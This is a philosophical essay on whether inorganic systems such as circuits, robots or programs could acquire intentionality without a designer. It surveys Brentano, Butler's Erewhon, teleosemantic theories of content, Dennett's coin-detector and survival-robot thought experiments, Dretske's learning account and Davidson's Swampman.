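# Whether Inorganic Systems Could Spontaneously Acquire Intentionality

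## What intentionality is, and the argument that it could arise again

Intentionality is the property of being about something or directed at it. A belief that it is raining is about the rain, and a desire for chocolate is directed at chocolate, but a stone is not about anything. On the usual scientific account, the young Earth held only rock, water and gas, which are not about anything either. It now holds animals that believe and want things, and no designer seems to have given them that capacity. If matter acquired intentionality once without a designer, perhaps it could do so again in an inorganic system, which here means any system not made of living cells, such as a chemical solution, a circuit, a robot or a running program.

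Intentionality is the property of being about something, and it has little to do with acting on purpose. An intention to finish an article by Friday has intentionality because it is about finishing the article. Beliefs, fears and memories have it too, even when they lead nobody to act. The word's root is the Latin verb *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow whose arrows fly at different targets.

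Things outside the mind can be about something too. In *Intentionality* (2007), the philosopher Jeff Speaks includes among his examples the lines on a street map, which are about the streets, and the needle of a car's fuel gauge, which is about the petrol in the tank. He also includes the name "Zeus", which purports to stand for someone even though Zeus doesn't exist.

Franz Brentano, who brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, was puzzled that thoughts can be directed at things that don't exist. Ordinary relations hold only between things that exist. Cleopatra could kiss Caesar only if both were real, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed. Brentano concluded that only minds have this directedness, and wrote that "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it." Most recent theorists disagree, Speaks reports. They expect that physicists' final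 list of basic properties will not include aboutness, so, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor put it, "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." Whether a circuit could have aboutness depends a good deal on what that something else is.

### Content and misrepresentation

The content of a state consists of what the state is about and how the state presents it. Suppose Ava looks at the evening sky and believes that Hesperus is shining. She does not believe that Phosphorus is shining, because she thinks Phosphorus is a different planet. Both are names for Venus, so the two beliefs would be about the same planet, but they differ in content because they present it differently.

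A state with content can fit the world or fail to fit it, and there are two directions of fit. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a shopping list. A customer shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down what the customer puts in the bag. If the bag doesn't match the customer's list, the mistake is in the shopping and the list can stay the same. If it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has to correct the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list in that they are true or false, while desires are like the customer's in that the world either satisfies them or doesn't.

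A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts. Many philosophers treat the capacity to misrepresent as the test of whether a state has content at all, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004). For example, a belief that today is sunny is false on a rainy day, and a state that could never be false would not be that belief. Anyone who credits a cell or a circuit with intentionality must therefore explain what would count as its getting something wrong. Explaining why the state has one particular content rather than another is a separate task, and a theory can do well on the first and badly on the second.

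### Correlation, goal-seeking and consciousness

Tree rings fail the test because they cannot misrepresent anything. Twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree lived twelve years, but only in the way that smoke means fire. Philosophers call this natural meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that it cannot be false. If Colleen's spots mean measles in this sense, then she has measles. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles", however, keeps its meaning even when she is well. A tree may add no ring in a very bad year, and a person who counts its rings will then get its age wrong, but the mistake is the person's.

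A thermostat is a harder case because it seems to want something. In a simple model, a metal strip bends as the room cools, closing a switch that starts the heating. As the room warms, the strip bends back and the heating stops. The bend correlates with the temperature, as tree rings correlate with years, but the device also brings the room back towards a set temperature whenever the weather changes it. Engineers call this negative feedback. People naturally describe thermostats in mental terms. The philosopher John Searle, quoted in Murphy (2014), remarks that he says his thermostat "perceives changes in the temperature" and his carburettor "knows when to enrich the mixture", but he takes such talk as metaphor. What it ascribes is usually called "as if" intentionality. Biochemists also talk this way when they write that an enzyme corrects its own errors.

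Some scientists think that systems far too simple to have minds can have real goals. Researchers at CLEA, a centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, call a system goal-seeking only if it acts to keep itself going and succeeds even when something disturbs it. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness* includes bacteria and plants but excludes convection cells, the circular currents in a liquid heated from below, because a small drop in the temperature difference can destroy them. The researchers also say that goal-seeking systems need no internal representation of their goals, so showing that a system pursues a goal in their sense does not settle whether any state inside it is about that goal.

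Consciousness is a separate matter, concerning what an experience is like for the one who has it, such as how a pain feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would agree that explaining aboutness would not by itself explain why pains feel as they do. Each also seems to occur without the other. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and it is hard to say what an itch is about, although Speaks notes the reply that a pain may be about the part of the body where one feels it. But some philosophers hold that aboutness has its source in consciousness. If they are right, a machine without experience could have no aboutness of its own.

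### Derived, original and intrinsic intentionality

The street map passes the test of misrepresentation, since it can show a bridge that is not there, but nobody thinks the map has a mind. Its aboutness is derived, in that it comes entirely from people who gave the marks a use or a meaning. Daniel Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, gives the example of an encyclopedia loaded into a computer that answers typed questions. A naive user might suppose that somebody was inside, but on the common view the answers would still mean something only because of what people do with them.

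His main example is a coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the detector into a certain physical state, and the machine accepts the coin. Some metal slugs put it into the same state, but accepting a slug is a mistake only because the machine's owners want quarters. If the detector is shipped to Panama, it will also accept quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984, which have the same weight, size and metal as the American coin. Once a local drinks company has chosen the machine to collect balboas, accepting a balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the detector has changed.

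According to a common argument, not all aboutness can be borrowed in this way. A sentence has its meaning because speakers connect it with certain thoughts. As David Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics*, if those thoughts had their meaning only because further thoughts interpreted them, the explanation would never end. So something must have original intentionality, which is aboutness that does not come from the intentionality of anything else.

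The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* records that writers often use "intrinsic" to mean "original", but it is better to distinguish the two. A state's aboutness is intrinsic if it needs no one's interpretation now, whereas whether it is original depends on where it came from. Dennett's story of a robot that a person builds to protect his hibernating body until the year 2401 can illustrate the difference. Suppose the builder gave the robot's states their contents, and everyone who knew how to read them then died. If the states were still about fuel and danger, their aboutness would be intrinsic without being original.

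Dennett himself distrusts the whole contrast. He argues that human intentionality is derived as well, with natural selection in the place of the engineer. Part of this is a matter of words, because he also insists that natural selection represents nothing. If "derived" means borrowed from other intentional states, then a content that a creature owes to selection is original after all, and Dennett is using the word more widely. (The substantive part of his claim is that no deeper fact fixes exactly what our thoughts mean.)

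Having a designer does not necessarily rule out original intentionality. The philosopher of mind Fred Dretske wrote to Dennett that an artifact could not have it at the moment of creation but might acquire it later, and he expected this to happen through learning. What the engineers had planned would be only an assigned function, but states that took on a role through the machine's own interactions with its surroundings might come to have a meaning that nobody had assigned.

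### Three senses of "spontaneous"

A capacity arises spontaneously if no one specified it. This could happen by pure chance, if a single accident assembled the whole arrangement, for example if lightning fused scrap metal into a working eye.

Intentionality could also arise by selection without a designer. Small variations occur by chance, the variants that work better leave more copies, and a capacity builds up over many generations. This selection is not random, even though in nature no intelligent agent does it.

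The remaining possibility is that intentionality arises in a designed system as a by-product that nobody specified. Engineers might train a program to win at a board game, and the program might develop an internal state that tracks what its opponent is planning. The engineers chose the game, the machinery and the measure of success, but not that state. Robots and programs that "evolve" in a computer also belong in this category, since someone set up the contest even if selection produced the result.

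Biologists explain animal minds as the result of natural selection, without a designer. Evidence from animals is therefore barely relevant to whether intentionality could arise by pure chance, and it is relevant to trained programs only to the extent that training resembles selection.

### Samuel Butler's argument

The English writer Samuel Butler gave the argument from the Earth's history its best-known early form in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). He had begun writing on the theme in New Zealand, where the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his article "Darwin among the Machines" on 13 June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* was published. He rewrote the article twice, and it became "The Book of the Machines", a part of the novel that the narrator presents as translated from a treatise by a writer of the imaginary country Erewhon.

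The treatise opens with the Earth as "a hot round ball with a crust gradually cooling." The writer suggests that a human observer who knew no physical science, and who saw this ball as if it were some other world, would have pronounced it impossible for anything conscious to come out of it. The observer would have been wrong, so it would be rash to say that no new kind of mind can develop merely because we see no sign of one.

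The treatise argues that machines could become conscious even though those of its day seemed to have no minds, since a mollusc "has not much consciousness" either. The writer supposes that conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, compares this with how far machines have advanced in the last thousand, and asks what they may become if the world lasts another twenty million. He says he fears no existing machine, but the speed of the change alarms him, and he wants the more advanced machines destroyed while people can still do it.

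Butler uses the word "consciousness" throughout, but one of his examples fits intentionality better. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall to the window. The writer says of the potato, "He knows perfectly well what he wants and how to get it." He answers the objection that this is only chemistry and mechanics by asking whether every sensation is chemical and mechanical too.

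Later in *Erewhon*, the writer considers two possibilities. One is that much of the action people call mechanical already contains some consciousness, in which case the higher machines contain the germs of it. The other is that plants and crystals have none, and so, given evolution, humans descend from things that had no consciousness. In that second case, there is no prior reason to think it improbable that conscious machines could descend from the present ones, except that machines appear to have no reproductive system. The writer promises to show that this appearance is false.

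It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant all this. Some reviewers thought the chapters were meant to make Darwin look absurd. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition, professing "the most profound admiration" for Darwin's theory. He also described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at another book that he declined to name.

### The argument in premises

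Butler's treatise leaves some of its assumptions unstated. It takes evolution for granted and supports the likeness between organisms and machines mostly by example, as when the writer calls a hen's eggshell a piece of pottery and as much a machine as an egg-cup. The version of the argument below replaces consciousness with intentionality and includes the missing steps.

1. The early Earth held no intentional states. The geological and fossil record bears on this, and so does philosophical argument, since anyone who believes that all matter has mental properties will reject it.
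2. Some intentional states exist now. This is mainly a matter for philosophical argument, because a few philosophers deny that beliefs and desires are real, but experiments on what animals and single cells can sense and learn help to show where such states might begin.
3. No designer put them there. Fossils, genomes and comparisons between living species bear on how minds evolved, and mathematical models can show whether signals could acquire meaning with nobody intending it.
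4. Nothing essential to the process was peculiar to living matter. The relevant evidence comes from experiments on inorganic matter, from simulated evolution and from the study of trained AI systems, and philosophical theories that tie aboutness to life or to consciousness count against the premise if they are true.
5. Therefore an inorganic system could acquire intentional states too.

The "could" in the conclusion might mean only that the idea involves no contradiction, that the laws of nature permit it, or that it is fairly likely given enough time. Butler's writer makes only the weak claim that the event is not improbable in advance. To claim that it is likely, one would also need to know how easily intentionality arose on Earth and whether it arose more than once.

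## Whether natural selection and learning can create meaning that nobody intended

The argument from the Earth's history assumes that nobody had to put meaning into animals. Most people accept that natural selection made wings without a designer, but meaning is harder to explain. A belief can be false, and it is not obvious how a process with no aims could set a standard that a state might fail to meet. Teleosemantic theories try to explain this by holding that a state's content depends on what natural selection, or in some cases learning, favoured it for doing.

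### How a signal gets its content

The simpler theory that a state is about whatever causes it cannot explain how a state could ever be wrong. Suppose a state in Joan's head means "cat" because cats cause it, and one evening a small fox causes it too. Joan seems to have made a mistake, but if the state means whatever causes it, then it means "cat or small fox" and she was right. Any further cause would be added to the meaning in the same way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Joan's case to show why causes alone cannot determine what a state means.

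Teleosemanticists turn to functions because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A heart's function is to pump blood, and a diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but this is not their function, because the noise did not help anyone's ancestors survive. In 1991, the philosopher Karen Neander defined the proper function of an organism's part as whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and that caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Some philosophers count only recent selection, because functions can lapse. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flying, but penguins' flippers no longer have that function.

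A heart has a function but is not about anything. What turns a state into a representation, according to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, is its place between a producer that sends it and a consumer that responds to it. Papineau illustrates this with the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into trees. They look up at the eagle call and down at the snake call. His analysis of the eagle call has four steps:

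1. The monkey that hears the call, which is the consumer, responds by looking up.
2. Natural selection favoured this response because it helped monkeys to survive.
3. Looking up helps a monkey to survive when there is an eagle about, and is otherwise a waste of effort.
4. So the call means that there is an eagle about. It is true if there is one and false if there isn't.

The analysis does not involve anyone's intentions or what makes the monkeys call. Papineau imagines that they give the eagle call so readily that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. The call would still mean "eagle", because only real eagles make looking up worthwhile. Selection can favour a signal that is usually false, because a monkey loses little by looking up needlessly but may die if it misses an eagle. Similarly, almost all sperm die without fertilising an egg, though that is what they are for.

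The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal. If a monkey's visual system goes into a certain state and its motor system responds by making it look up, the state means "eagle" for the same reason the call does. Papineau thinks this ends the regress in which every thought needs a further thought to interpret it, because the consumer interprets the signal by acting, and the action doesn't need to be interpreted in turn.

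Millikan's version applies to whole systems of signals. A honey bee that has found nectar performs a dance in which the direction and length of one part, the waggle run, correspond to the direction and distance of the nectar. Other bees use the dance to guide their flight, and in the past they found food when it matched the nectar's location by this rule. The rule gives every dance its content, including a dance of a length that no bee has performed before, so selection did not have to act on each message separately.

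### What a frog's signal means

Frogs dart out their tongues at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies. A frog may also snap at and swallow a lead pellet tossed past it. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the signal from the frog's eye is false in that case. The signal is false if it means that there is a fly, but true if it means only that there is something small, dark and moving.

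Jerry Fodor used the frog example to argue against teleosemantics. Suppose that every fly in the frog's surroundings is small, dark and moving, and that nothing else there is. Catching flies and catching small, dark, moving things then always happen together and benefit the frog equally. Fodor concluded that biologists could equally well describe the frog's detector as a device for finding flies or for finding small, dark, moving things. But if the detector's content depends on which description a biologist prefers, natural selection has not fixed it.

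Part of the answer is that when two properties always occur together, selection can favour a trait for the one that does some good. Every healthy heart both pumps and thumps, but selection favoured hearts for pumping. Similarly, frogs have lived on the nutrients in flies, not on their colour. Millikan points out in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that a fly's being a black speck plays no direct part in how catching it helps frogs reproduce.

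The problem remains, because the fly's colour matters at an earlier point. Its dark, moving shape triggers the frog's visual system, the tongue catches it, the stomach digests it, the nutrients enter the blood and eventually there are more frogs. Selection favoured the whole sequence. Even without Fodor's perfect coincidence, a theorist has to say which step the signal is about, and the main theories differ on this.

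Millikan bases a signal's meaning on what its consumer needs. The frog's prey-catching system exists to feed the frog, and it succeeded in the past when there was food in front of it, so the signal means "frog food". Papineau narrows this down by asking what each part of the animal is supposed to do. The heart has not malfunctioned if the blood it pumps carries no oxygen, since the lungs may have failed. Nor has the prey-catching system malfunctioned if the frog catches a fly and cannot digest it. Its specific function is to catch flying insects, so the signal means that a flying insect is in a certain direction. Papineau used to think the signal had no definite content, but he changed his mind after seeing how to use this idea, which comes from Neander.

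Neander determines what a signal is about by looking at what its producer can respond to. A frog's eye cannot detect nutrients, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had. It favoured visual systems that responded to small, dark, moving things, so that is what the signal is about. She argues that the signal is about the thing rather than the light coming from it because responding to the light was a means of responding to the thing, not the reverse.

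| Theorist | What the signal means | Is the signal false when the frog snaps at a pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | There is frog food here | Yes |
| Papineau | There is a flying insect in that direction | Yes |
| Neander | There is something small, dark and moving here | No |
| Dennett | No fact decides between these | It depends on the interpretation |

Neander's theory still allows for mistakes, though fewer. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Its signal is then false, because nothing small is moving past.

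Paul Pietroski devised a story that shows how these theories differ. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures whose only enemies, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu an inner state that red things cause, together with a liking for red. These kimu climb the nearest hill each morning to see the sunrise, so they escape the snorf and leave more offspring. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf nearby, because the absence of snorf made the climb useful. Pietroski finds this absurd, because the kimu would run to a red flag in a crowd of snorf and might not recognise a snorf if they saw one. On Neander's theory, the state means "red", as Pietroski thinks it should.

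Papineau replies that people who share Pietroski's reaction are imagining creatures with general vision, who could also use the state to find apples or avoid blood. He agrees that a state with so many uses might well mean "red". But if the state only ever sends the kimu uphill away from danger, he sees nothing strange in saying that it is about the danger. This seems a fair reply, and it suggests that a state's content becomes more definite as a creature puts it to more uses. It also means that a very simple system, living or not, may have a state that can be wrong but has no neat English translation.

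### Dennett's coin detector and survival robot

Dennett thinks human thoughts are in the same position as the frog's signal. Part of his argument is the coin detector whose move to Panama changes which coins it is right to accept. He says the change depends on why the machine is there. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise picked it for its ability to detect balboas, it is already right when it accepts its first one. If it reached Panama by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something as soon as somebody notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work. Dennett also imagines adding a counter that reads 1,435,792 after ten years of service in America. He thinks this record would make no difference if the franchise had chosen the machine for its new job.

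Few philosophers object to treating a vending machine this way. Dennett then describes a man called Jones, who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Jones is then taken to a planet that has no horses, only "schmorses", which look just like them, and is shown one. He might now believe falsely that he sees a horse, or believe truly that he sees a schmorse. According to Dennett, Fodor and Searle insist that there is a fact about which of these Jones believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks that Jones is like the vending machine's coin detector, and that when two interpretations fit equally well, there is no further fact to discover.

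He uses the example of a robot that guards a sleeper until the year 2401 to answer people who think a person is too unlike a vending machine for the comparison to work. The sleeper could put the hibernation capsule in a fixed building with a good supply of energy, which is roughly how plants live, but the building could not move if someone ran a motorway through the site. So the sleeper builds a robot that can travel, as animals do. Because nobody will be awake to direct it, the robot has to find its own energy, anticipate dangers and make its own plans. It may have to compete or ally itself with other people's robots. It will need to monitor its own states and be able to report on them. It could also go wrong in a way its builder never imagined, if another robot persuaded it to give up its mission.

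If all artifacts have only derived intentionality, then so does this robot, however well it talks and plans. Dennett argues that human beings have a similar origin. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. On this view, our brains exist because they helped genes to last, much as the robot exists to help the sleeper last. So if the robot's states have only derived intentionality because of what the robot is for, ours do too. Anyone who thinks our intentionality is original despite this origin needs another reason to deny original intentionality to the robot.

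Unlike the sleeper, genes have no plan, and Dennett admits that they "could not be more stupid". He answers that natural selection can still favour a design for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts for pumping, without representing the reason. He says that if anything deserves to be called original, it is the purposes of natural selection, since they come from no earlier source. A critic can accept all this and still call human thoughts original, since they are not borrowed from anyone else.

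### Objections to Dennett

*Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains Searle's view that nothing is a computer by virtue of its physics alone. People treat some physical states as symbols and give those symbols whatever meaning they have. Brains are different, he thinks, because they have intentionality of their own. If he is right, the sleeper's robot has no beliefs, however much it resembles us in other respects. Dennett's dilemma does not refute this, because Searle's distinction between us and the robot does not depend on the purposes for which either exists.

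Another objection rests on what people seem to know about their own minds. The philosopher Saul Kripke discusses a rule he calls "quus", which gives the same answers as "plus" for every sum a person has done so far but different answers for some others. Nothing in the person's past behaviour shows which rule they meant. Yet it seems bizarre to say that I have to guess whether I mean "plus", and Kripke has some sympathy with the reply that I know it directly. If so, unlike the coin detector's meaning, mine is not open to interpretation. Dennett thinks naturalists have to give up this confidence. There is a reason why a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, though the cuckoo has no idea what it is. Unlike the cuckoo, we can think about our reasons, but Dennett does not believe this gives us infallible access to what our thoughts mean.

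Jonathan Bennett makes a narrower objection in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. He argues that a vending machine lacks the most elementary feature of intentionality because it is never true that the machine does whatever it "thinks" will bring it a coin; it follows a fixed routine. He therefore calls Dennett's chapter on the vending machine unsuccessful. His objection may well be right about the coin detector, but it does not apply to the survival robot, which changes its plans according to what it takes the situation to be.

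Dretske objects to a different part of the theory, Dennett's view that we find functions and meanings in things by taking the "intentional stance", which means explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. In *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (2009), Dretske's test of whether someone understands thought is whether they could give a recipe for making it from parts that cannot already think. The recipe cannot include interpretive stances, because taking a stance already requires a mind. Dretske compares including them to making candy out of candy. This seems a serious difficulty for explaining how the first minds arose, since no one existed then to interpret them.

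Foss, in *On the evolution of intentionality as seen from the intentional stance* (1994), also doubts that viewing evolution in this way explains much. He takes it as agreed that evolution produced our capacity for thought and language. But he argues that people are "Unmeant Meaners", creatures whose thoughts have meaning that nothing else gave them, an idea Dennett had mocked.

In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, Bence Nanay (2006) accuses Dennett of misunderstanding natural selection, and asks whether selection explains our intentionality in the way that a programmer's work explains a computer's. Some philosophers of biology, led by Elliott Sober, think that selection cannot explain why an organism has the traits it has. Suppose an animal inherits a useful trait from her mother, in whom it arose by mutation, while her uncle lacks the trait and dies. Mutation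 and inheritance explain why she has it. Selection eliminated her uncle, but she would have had the trait even if he had lived.

Neander answers that selection can explain traits when it is cumulative, so that each generation's changes build on earlier ones. The survivors of one round are the organisms in which the next useful mutation can happen, so the deaths of their rivals make a complicated organ more likely to appear. Nanay has also argued against Sober, but his objection here is only that Dennett relies on one side of an unsettled debate.

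He presses harder on the way biologists sort traits into types. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed that very corkscrew, or others of its type, to open them. My heart is for pumping blood because selection favoured my ancestors' hearts for pumping, but this follows only if my heart belongs to the same type as theirs. Nanay considers three ways of deciding that:

- **By function.** Hearts would be the things whose function is to pump blood. But function is what the theory is meant to explain, so this is circular.
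- **By shape.** Fish, amphibians and birds have hearts with different numbers of chambers, and a malformed heart is still a heart.
- **By descent.** An eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian come from copies of the same genes, but one is a wing and the other is a leg.

Counting only recent ancestors would not remove the circularity. The eagle's eye is of the same type as the ancient amphibian's eye, so a distant ancestor counts in that case. It counts because selection kept favouring eyes for seeing, whereas it stopped favouring forelimbs for walking. Nanay concludes that "recent" means "since the function last changed", which makes the definition circular again.

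If this objection works, it undermines most teleosemantic theories as well as Dennett's comparison between people and computers, because Neander's definition of a proper function also refers to parts of the same type. But the objection may be answerable. Biologists could trace a part back through the copies that led to it and ask which effects of those earlier parts most recently helped to keep the line going, without first deciding whether to call the part a wing or a leg. Nanay himself later proposed that a trait's function depends on what would help the organism now, regardless of its history, though other philosophers have criticised that theory heavily. Nanay does not claim that computers cannot think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

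Millikan and Dennett both believe that natural selection is the source of meaning, but Dennett thinks that nature's purposes are always partly open to interpretation. Millikan replies that Dennett confuses what we can find out with what happened: "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history." In her view, there is a fact about which effects helped our ancestors to reproduce, even if the evidence is gone.

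Millikan does not think that selection always fixes a single purpose. A peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting a mate, and a perceptual state could similarly have two jobs that need slightly different information. The frog's signal is also vague, because nothing settles whether its tongue works by catching a fly, some nutrition or certain protein molecules. But she insists that these problems are local. Some philosophers, following W. V. Quine, think that the meaning of each of our concepts depends on the meanings of many others, so an interpreter could reassign them all together and fit the evidence equally well. Nature has no beliefs or reasoning, so natural selection gives an interpreter nothing to reassign. Millikan seems to be right about functions, but it is harder to say whether definite functions are enough to give human beliefs definite contents.

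### Dretske on learning

Dretske agreed that content depends on functions, but for some time he thought that only learning could make that content definite. In his account, one state indicates another if, given normal background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. An indication can't be false, so to account for error he proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and misrepresents when it fails in that function.

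Certain marine bacteria show why he was not satisfied with this. Oxygen harms them, and they contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. But the magnets may have only the function of indicating the local direction of magnetic north, in which case they are working perfectly and the bacteria have not made a mistake about where the oxygen is. A second sense, such as one that made the bacteria swim away from light, would not settle the question, because their inner state might then simply indicate "magnetic north or less light".

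A creature that learns can keep adding new ways to detect the same thing. Dretske thought that its inner state would then have to be about the thing itself, because there would be no fixed list of cues, such as magnetic fields and lights, for it to be about instead. Stephen Stich summarises how conditioning is supposed to produce such a state. A rat gets food if it presses a bar while a lamp is on. It already has an inner state that indicates the lamp, but at first this state has no connection with pressing. The rat gets food when it happens to press at the right time, and after many trials the state makes it press. The state now controls the rat's behaviour because it indicates the lamp. Indicating the lamp has become its function, and Dretske regards it as a simple belief.

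This result can occur without anyone intending it, so Dretske expected that an artifact such as the survival robot could acquire original intentionality by learning but could not be built with it. He applied the same rule to living things and denied that they could have innate beliefs.

Fodor objected that this account needs a sharp line between training and use, and there isn't one. Suppose a camera flash also sets off the rat's inner state. If this happens during training, the flash helped give the state its meaning, so the state means "lamp or flash". If it happens afterwards, the state still means "lamp" and is false. According to Dennett, Fodor asked whether a whistle blows when training ends. Animals learn all their lives, so any cutoff the theorist picks will be arbitrary.

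This objection is strong if a state means whatever triggered it during training, but weaker if its content depends on the conditions under which the response was rewarded. The rat gets food when it presses while the lamp is on, but not when it presses after a flash. Reacting to the flash would therefore count as a mistake even on the first day, and no whistle would be needed. Papineau treats learned functions roughly this way, since he allows desires to get their content from what rewarded the creature in the past. This repair gives up Dretske's idea that content rests mainly on what a state reliably indicates. It also leaves open whether the state is about the lamp or the chance of food, which is the frog problem again.

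Other critics doubt that learning helps at all. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also thinks Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

Dennett adds that Dretske has no good reason to hold that only learning can create meaning. Natural selection is also a process of trial and error, spread over many lifetimes, so if learning can give a state a meaning during one animal's life, selection should be able to do the same for a species. Dretske's restriction also makes it hard to explain how an animal could misperceive anything with senses it was born with. Dretske later seems to have dropped the restriction as a general requirement, while still holding that only learning gives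 a state the kind of content that explains an animal's behavior.

Dretske also came to think that a very basic kind of aboutness is common in nature. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Dretske's Compass* sets out his argument that an ordinary compass has original intentionality. A compass indicates magnetic north but not the home of the polar bears, even if the two are in the same direction, so it seems to be directed at one and not the other. People make compasses, but not the connection between a magnet and the Earth's field. If this counts as intentionality, inorganic things already have it. However, a compass that is merely indicating cannot be wrong, so it fails the usual test for content.

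### Whether meaning needs a designer

The teleosemantic account of the monkeys' call explains how a signal could be true or false without anyone having intended it to mean something. It does not prove that meaning arose this way, but it answers the claim that unintended meaning is impossible in principle. The disputes about frogs and kimu do not undermine this answer, because the rival theorists disagree about which content selection produces, and none of them appeals to a designer to settle the matter.

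Dennett's main opponents, Searle, Fodor, Dretske and Foss, all believe that human thoughts are about things without anyone having given them their meaning. They disagree with Dennett about whether artifacts are like us, and about whether there is always a fact about what we mean. Someone could therefore reject teleosemantics altogether and still accept that no designer was needed for meaning to arise on Earth. But they would lack an explanation of how it arose that could be applied to machines.

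It is less certain that a theory of alarm calls can be extended to human thought. People can want to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, for example, but natural selection never favoured that desire. Papineau could say that its concepts got their content from simpler desires and beliefs, but no one has worked this out in full. Philosophers also disagree about how much progress such theories have made. In the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a philosopher who thinks they made important progress recalls three colleagues with links to Rutgers University saying that the project's failure was accepted wisdom there. Tyler Burge objects that standard teleosemantic theories credit some systems with representations they do not have.

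Under these theories, intentionality is also unlikely to arise by pure chance. On the standard versions, an exact copy of a person that formed by accident would have no beliefs, because its parts would have no history of selection. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Millikan thinks no one should expect such an accident anyway. If the ink marks on part of a sheet of paper match the streets around a house in Stockholm, we expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of the city only if we suppose somebody drew a map. Similarly, a few sensible-looking movements give us no reason to expect more unless selection or learning produced them.

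A further question is what kind of history an inorganic system would need. Papineau calls representation a biological phenomenon, but his four steps do not mention cells and require only that something favoured a response because of what it achieved. Simple competition is probably not enough. Nanay describes a pool of clay crystals in which the fastest-growing crystal takes over while its structure stays the same across generations. This is selection of a sort, but no changes build up, and even Neander agrees that such a process cannot explain how a useful trait came about. The philosopher Justin Garson argues that parts can acquire functions without reproducing, so long as some of them last because of what they do while others disappear, as may happen with connections in the brain. If he is right, a machine might acquire states with content without ever copying itself.

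## Rival accounts: self-maintenance, living matter and consciousness

Some philosophers deny that content depends on a history of selection or learning, and try to base intentionality on what a system is like now. Their theories differ on which inorganic systems could have it.

### Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, appears to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write articles on philosophy. Nobody can tell him from Davidson. If Swampman has thoughts, then intentionality can arise by pure chance in a single step.

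Davidson thinks that Swampman has no thoughts. It cannot recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and it means nothing by the sound "house", because it never learned the word. He holds that thoughts get their contents from a thinker's interactions with things, not from natural selection. For example, if only sightings of the moon cause someone to accept a sentence, the sentence probably means that the moon is there. In a footnote, Davidson says that an object created accidentally or artificially could think, and that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire the necessary causal history. On this view, a machine would need its own history of interacting with things, but not an evolutionary history.

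In *On Swampkinds* (1996), Ruth Millikan argues that Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly, because selection never favoured their predecessors for doing anything. If his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, she says, that is as much its function as thinking. So nothing counts as using his brain wrongly, which means he cannot think falsely and therefore cannot think truly either.

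Someone might reply that Swampman's present dispositions are enough to make one of his states about Davidson's wife, because she sets it off and hardly anyone else does. Millikan answers that his dispositions are much less tidy than this. He might mistake her sister for her, he would fail to recognise her in a good disguise, and there may be a woman in Australia who would fool him completely if they met. To discount such cases, we have to say that they don't happen under normal conditions, and Millikan argues that only history can tell us which conditions are normal. The conditions in which people usually live can't tell us, because someone at a magicians' convention is still breathing ordinary air in ordinary light. This is a good argument that nothing settles exactly whom Swampman is thinking of, but a weaker argument that he is not thinking at all, since Millikan accepts that a frog's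 signal can be vague and still have content.

She also argues that the dispute is not only about the word "thinking". Science studies what she calls real kinds, groups whose members resemble each other for a reason. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs are copies of earlier frogs and selection has removed most of the failures. Davidson belongs to the human kind through his ancestry, and he belongs to a kind with Swampman because their inner structure is the same. But no kind narrower than "physical object" contains both Swampman and the rest of us. We can infer that Swampman's mouth waters at food, but only because Davidson's does.

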